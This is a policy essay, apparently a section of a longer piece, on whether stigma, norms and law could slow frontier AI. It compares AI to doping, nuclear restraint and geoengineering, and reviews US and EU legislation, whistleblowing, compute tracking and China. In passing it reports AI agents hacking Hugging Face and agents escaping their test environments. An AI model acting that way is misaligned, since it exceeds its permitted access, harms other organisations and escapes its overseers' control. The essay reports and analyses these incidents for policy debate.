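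### Two surveys of technologies that people held back

Other researchers have started from technologies that people did not pursue, instead of norms that changed. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then work through a standard list of questions about the promising ones.

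Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In human challenge trials, researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, about a thousand times its cost.

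Several lessons fit the cases in the table. Norms restrain people most when enforceable regulation backs them, as it did once the NIH made its guidelines a condition of grants. Scientists have the most influence while a technology is young, as recombinant DNA was in 1974. Norms also vary by country. Nuclear power is far more acceptable in France than in Italy, and the Fukushima accident led Germany to close reactors but hardly changed policy in Britain.

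Heninger's cases also show how quickly a taboo can end. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of geoengineering papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Granovetter's model would predict such a rise if many scientists had been waiting for someone respected to go first.

The biggest doubt about these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technology. A cooler planet would be worth trillions, but no company could charge for it. The same doubt applies to cases in the table. Nixon's staff thought germ weapons were nearly useless, and the first Maven contract was tiny by Google's standards. Doping, by contrast, benefited the athletes who did it, and rules alone did very little to stop them.

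*Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog, covers many more cases in much less depth. Maas lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and sorts them by apparent cause. Countries gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. Even after Truman's decision, nobody built the bomb Edward Teller designed to be 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In England, people avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

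Moral concern is seldom the whole explanation for the cases in this list. Maas finds that the causes included cost, doubts about feasibility, bureaucratic infighting and diplomatic bargaining, and that treaties, public pressure or worries about risk seem to have been decisive in only a few cases. The evidence on Nixon's decision is consistent with this.

Maas also argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that countries built but pay little attention to abandoned plans, and later assume that those plans would never have worked. This is probably right, and it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks technology can't be stopped. But failed attempts at restraint, such as petitions that nobody answered, are also easily forgotten. Without a count of both the successes and the failures, we can't work out how often restraint succeeds.

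## What a comparably fast and lasting change in AI would require

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than law could. People tend to treat harmful things as evil, so if AI took enough jobs or caused enough outrage, they might come to see AI researchers the way they see arms dealers. Talented people would then choose other careers, investors would sell, and suppliers would turn AI companies away. Laws would also be easier to pass, because legislators struggle to restrict something the public does not already condemn. Miller thought such a backlash was fairly likely within 20 years and wanted it to stay peaceful.

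Holly Elmore, the organizer of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that a pause will "feel impossible until it feels inevitable." Elmore remembers AI safety experts saying in 2023 that a pause was all but impossible because voters did not care enough and found talk of extinction too strange. By June 2026, Elmore writes, Americans ranked AI danger above abortion and guns. Elmore thinks people judge what is acceptable by the opinions around them and then forget they ever thought otherwise, as many Americans have forgotten that they opposed same-sex marriage.

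Past changes tended to seem impossible beforehand to the people who lived through them, which agrees with Kuran's work on revolutions. But changes that never come also seem impossible, so the feeling doesn't show how likely a change is. Former opponents of same-sex marriage also gave up very little by accepting it, whereas a pause in AI development would cost AI companies and their investors a great deal.

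### Whether stigma could outweigh the money

Critics of Miller's argument think the disapproval would have to be nearly as universal as the taboo on incest. One pointed out that pornography makes a lot of money even though many people look down on it. Miller replied that a small crew can shoot a pornographic film for a few thousand dollars, while a frontier model requires enormous investment, skilled staff and rented computers, so disapproval could obstruct it at more points. His reply holds only if the people who control the money share the disapproval. Investors evidently did not in November 2026, when they bought Anthropic's shares despite the company's own warning about existential risk.

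Some stigma has appeared. Xataka's *En Silicon Valley hay trabajadores de las grandes tecnológicas* recounts Wired interviews with technology workers who hide their employer from people they date. One 23-year-old at Palantir, whom a date had called a devil, now says only that he works in AI. That he can use this answer to avoid stigma suggests that AI work is not as shameful as Miller predicted.

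AI users seem to respond to disapproval by hiding their use. Thorbecke's *Welcome to the 'don’t ask, don’t tell' AI economy* cites a survey across 47 countries in which 57 percent of employees admitted to using AI in ways they did not disclose. In another study, people rated colleagues who disclosed their AI use as far lazier, even when the work was identical. Athletes responded similarly once doping became shameful, denying it more than they gave it up.

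Stigma would probably affect recruitment most, but AI companies may come to depend less on recruits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models that write their own internal code and do more of the development work by themselves. A staff walkout might now only slow a laboratory that it would have stopped in 2023.

Another objection is that rivals would carry on. If Google closed its laboratories, Meta would take over the work, and if every American company stopped, a Chinese one would continue. This is a serious problem for a stigma that affects only one company or country, but it has less force against a rule that binds all the leading developers.

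The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think drastic measures rest on a mistaken view of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organizations makes sense if it is about to become an uncontrollable superintelligence, but does harm if AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies. Under such limits, everyone would depend on the same few models, and attackers could exploit a single flaw everywhere. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's capacity to absorb harm, for example by helping hospitals fix their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

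The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harm that has not happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the ordinary process of making law.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they may be roughly right about jobs but holds that the important question is whether AI will change human life more than any earlier technology. This does little to settle the disagreement, and the incidents of summer 2026 are a better answer to their position. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. The developer was responsible, rather than an outsider misusing a product,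 so Kapoor and Narayanan's own test of fairness favors regulating the developer. Their case for resilience remains strong for crimes that people commit with AI, but it is weaker for what a company's own systems do before release.

### A harm that people can see and trace

The attack on Hugging Face had both an identifiable victim and an identifiable source. The anti-doping campaign never had both in the case of Knud Enemark Jensen. But the attack did little damage, and most voters will never notice a break-in at a software company, though they do notice a data center on the edge of town.

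Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, the poll doesn't show how many of these voters were thinking about loss of control of AI and how many about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and energy costs, but Congress has not yet passed any of the bills on controlling advanced models.

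A worse incident could change the order. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, says in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. People would have to be able to blame the crisis on AI. If an AI agent brought down a hospital network and the cause looked like an ordinary software fault, the political effect might be small even if many patients suffered.

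### Whether insiders can speak

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but it is not necessarily illegal for a company to build a model it may be unable to control. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

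Researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain found a similar lifetime clause in their contracts in autumn 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifetime term for new employees, but older contracts still contain it. British law already voids any such clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, such as one about a danger to health and safety. One employee suspected that the clause was mainly meant to intimidate people, which it could do even if Google never took anyone to court.

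*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. This study is closer than public resignations to the independent evidence that Kuran's theory needs.

Some staff still speak up, though, and they still have some power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he backed out amid massive objections from OpenAI's employees.

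A bill pending in Congress would protect people who report serious AI dangers or lawbreaking. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. Of the conditions for a lasting change, whistleblower protection would be among the easiest to meet, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support it.

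### A few developers and a lot of money

Only six companies signed the White House accord in September, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the methods for building AI are widely known and that rivals can match the best models within months.

How many developers a rule must stop depends on its purpose. A rule meant to keep a capability from criminals must stop everyone who could copy it, and a few months' delay may be all that anyone can achieve. Slowing the frontier only requires stopping the leading companies, since nobody can copy a model that hasn't been built. But if the next group is six months behind and keeps working, a halt by the leaders alone would delay progress for only six months before that group took the lead.

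Commercial incentives are the harder obstacle. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with the Asilomar conference of 1975 and remarks that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back." Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, days after the company filed to go public. By then Anthropic was already suggesting a slowdown, provided its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce it.

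Any law that slows AI could also lower share prices straight away and so reduce other people's savings, which gives politicians a reason to hesitate. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI and partly because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off. The fall also suggests that investors respond much more to the prospect of regulation than to moral disapproval, so Miller may be wrong that stigma is stronger than law.

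### The threat of law

The industry's money did not secure a friendly Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI companies spent $250 million on the midterms, and that the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, but many of them had safe seats. Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules and is partly funded by Anthropic, backed 17 candidates, and ten won.

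*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most laws need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republicans. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) points out that President Trump can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member votes and no Democrat defects. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass every year. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, says Trump "changes his mind every day" and hopes to persuade him.

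Baseball's owners and players agreed to stricter steroid rules in 2005 without a new law, after televised hearings and a credible threat of legislation. AI companies may face similar hearings, since Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants their executives to testify under oath. But the president had denounced steroids, so baseball had less reason to expect a veto. An AI executive who expects the president to veto any new law can testify and change nothing.

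The main bill on catastrophic risk is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require companies to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the wider package would also override state laws on how companies build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Congress could therefore replace existing state rules with federal ones that depend on the commerce secretary's willingness to use them.

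Those state laws mostly require disclosure. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's law will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue.

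The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, according to The Next Web, so the investigations may show whether the Commission's powers reach far enough.

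### Outside checking

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, who may publish their findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. Baseball did not give outsiders this much access in the 1990s. But Mowshowitz found the access narrower than the companies had promised. An assessor who discovers a serious problem can only write about it.

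Oversight also gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP. The government has its own testing center, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask how changes in the center's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

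Governments would need to track computing power to find projects that nobody has disclosed to the assessors inside a company. The largest training runs take huge numbers of specialized chips, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a data center big enough to hold them is hard to hide. Inspectors would still have to find out how the chips were being used, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers.

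Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that monitoring data centers can last, since training keeps getting cheaper. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, and a rule covers any training run above 100 units. Three years later a developer could reach the same ability with

100 / 2³ = 12.5 units,

and the rule would miss it. Regulators could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to watch more and more buildings. Tracking therefore suits a rule about the frontier, where companies use the most chips they can get, better than a rule meant to keep an existing ability scarce.

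Governments have not yet shown that they can track the chips. Lau and colleagues write that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. WilmerHale mentions reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into suspected smuggling.

### China

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that China would win the race. If Chinese companies can match American models within months, an American pause would quickly erase the lead. But part of their speed comes from following American companies, and they might advance more slowly with nobody to follow. Nobody knows how much more slowly, and an American president is unlikely to count on it.

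China does regulate AI. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to undergo a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. But the measures deal largely with content and exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could comply fully while building the systems that worry Amodei.

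China would have little reason to accept a slowdown by the same proportion everywhere, because that would keep the United States ahead. A ceiling on capability would let followers catch up, so it would appeal more to Beijing than to Washington. Amodei's plan combines an eventual global agreement, which would need China's cooperation, with strict limits on chip exports, which are meant to hold China back. The export limits may be sensible if no agreement is possible, but they make one harder to negotiate.

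One proposal for a joint halt would have leading laboratories in several countries stop at the same time and under the same conditions, subject to verification. Fudan University in Shanghai has published a summary of it, but that is not evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. Each side would also remember that the Soviet Union signed the germ weapons treaty and then built a larger program in secret.

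### Where the doping comparison breaks down

The number of medals is the same whether athletes dope or not. If everyone stops, spectators lose little more than a few records, and the athletes keep their health. In the invented example, the two sprinters were each 3 units worse off when both doped, so they would both have welcomed a ban that worked.

AI companies might not be in that position. Suppose fast development exposes each of two companies to risks worth 3 units, but also brings each of them b units from customers who want better models. If both race, each ends up with

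b − 3.

If b is 1, each company loses 2 units and would welcome a rule that stopped them both. If b is 5, each gains 2 and would prefer to keep racing even if it fully trusted its rival to stop. The companies also bear only part of the risk. If the public bears 2 of the 3 units, each company gains from racing whenever b is above 1, although society as a whole still loses until b reaches 3. Doping mostly harms the person who does it, so athletes had a reason to want a rule against it, and AI companies may not have a similar reason to want a rule against racing.

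States also gain militarily and economically from AI, which no government could claim about EPO. The employees who use AI in secret evidently find it worth the risk to their reputations. But a norm about the pace of frontier development would let people keep the models they already have. They would have to wait for models they have never used, which is easier to ask of them than giving up a tool they rely on every day.

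Exclusion also works differently in AI than in sport. A suspended sprinter cannot compete for an Olympic medal, so a ban removes most of the reason to dope, but a company barred from selling a model can still use it to help build the next one. A penalty that applied only to sales, like Europe's power over market access, would not prevent that internal use. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a power that explicitly covers it.

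Sports bodies punish individuals as well as teams, which makes it harder for anyone to leave an employer to take the punishment. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would do something similar in AI. According to Crowell & Moring, it would impose criminal penalties on employees who deployed unauthorized systems or disabled safeguards. That would influence an engineer's decisions far more than a fine on the company, though it might also discourage the engineer from reporting a mistake.

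The American government has already shown that it can bar a developer's models. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Elmore welcomed this as a partial pause. But it is a weak model for a testing agency because officials could impose and lift it as they chose. Anti-doping agencies, by contrast, work from a published code, and athletes can appeal. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about governments that bypass normal lawmaking applies here. An AI company is more likely to accept a rule as legitimate if it knows in advance what counts as a violation.

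### The case against haste

A slowdown would delay any benefits from AI, including medical treatments. As with the deaths from coal smoke after Germany's nuclear exit, nobody could identify the victims. Statistics on the harms of regulation would not include someone who dies in 2030 of a disease that faster AI would have cured in 2029.

Supporters of a slowdown reply that a delay postpones benefits, while a catastrophe could end them. The trade-off is easy to write down. Let B be the value of AI's additional benefits per year, d the length of the delay in years, L the loss from a catastrophe, and q the amount by which the delay lowers its probability. The delay is worthwhile if

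q × L > d × B.

If an AI catastrophe would do as much harm as 100 years of AI would do good, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can reliably estimate that probability. AI has no record of accidents comparable to nuclear power's, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such figures are personal judgments. That weakens confident arguments for racing as much as those for stopping, because going ahead also assumes something about the probability of catastrophe.

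Work could also move abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software, but people could copy it and send it anywhere, and the government eventually gave up. A finished AI model is just as easy to copy. The research that produces frontier models is harder to move because it depends on particular people, investors and enormous data centers. When regulation and cost nearly stopped construction of new American reactors after the 1970s, no other country took over as a center of bold new reactor design. AI research would probably move more readily than reactor design did, since researchers can work from anywhere with a connection to the chips.

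Partisanship may be a more immediate danger. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who attacked the AI industry and won in states as conservative as Texas. If restraint becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may reject it for that reason. In Granovetter's terms, people who count only members of their own party will see few others acting even when half the country has acted. A rule that one party writes is also easier for the other to repeal. For now, the parties are not fully divided. A Republican and a Democrat wrote the FRONTIER Act together, and Florida's Republican governor-elect, Byron Donalds, favors state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose, even though the group had spent over $2 million on ads for him.

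Hurried rules may also address the wrong risk, as the Senate's attention to electricity bills suggests. Governments can correct a rule later, as NIH did with its recombinant DNA guidelines, but NIH relied on what biologists had learned by continuing to work under supervision. Irreplaceable, a group that modeled its new campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier AI development so that Congress has time to write good laws. Researchers could keep studying today's models during such a halt, but they could not learn how the safeguards perform on more capable ones. Slower development under close inspection would provide some of that evidence, but it would also mean continuing to take some of the risk.
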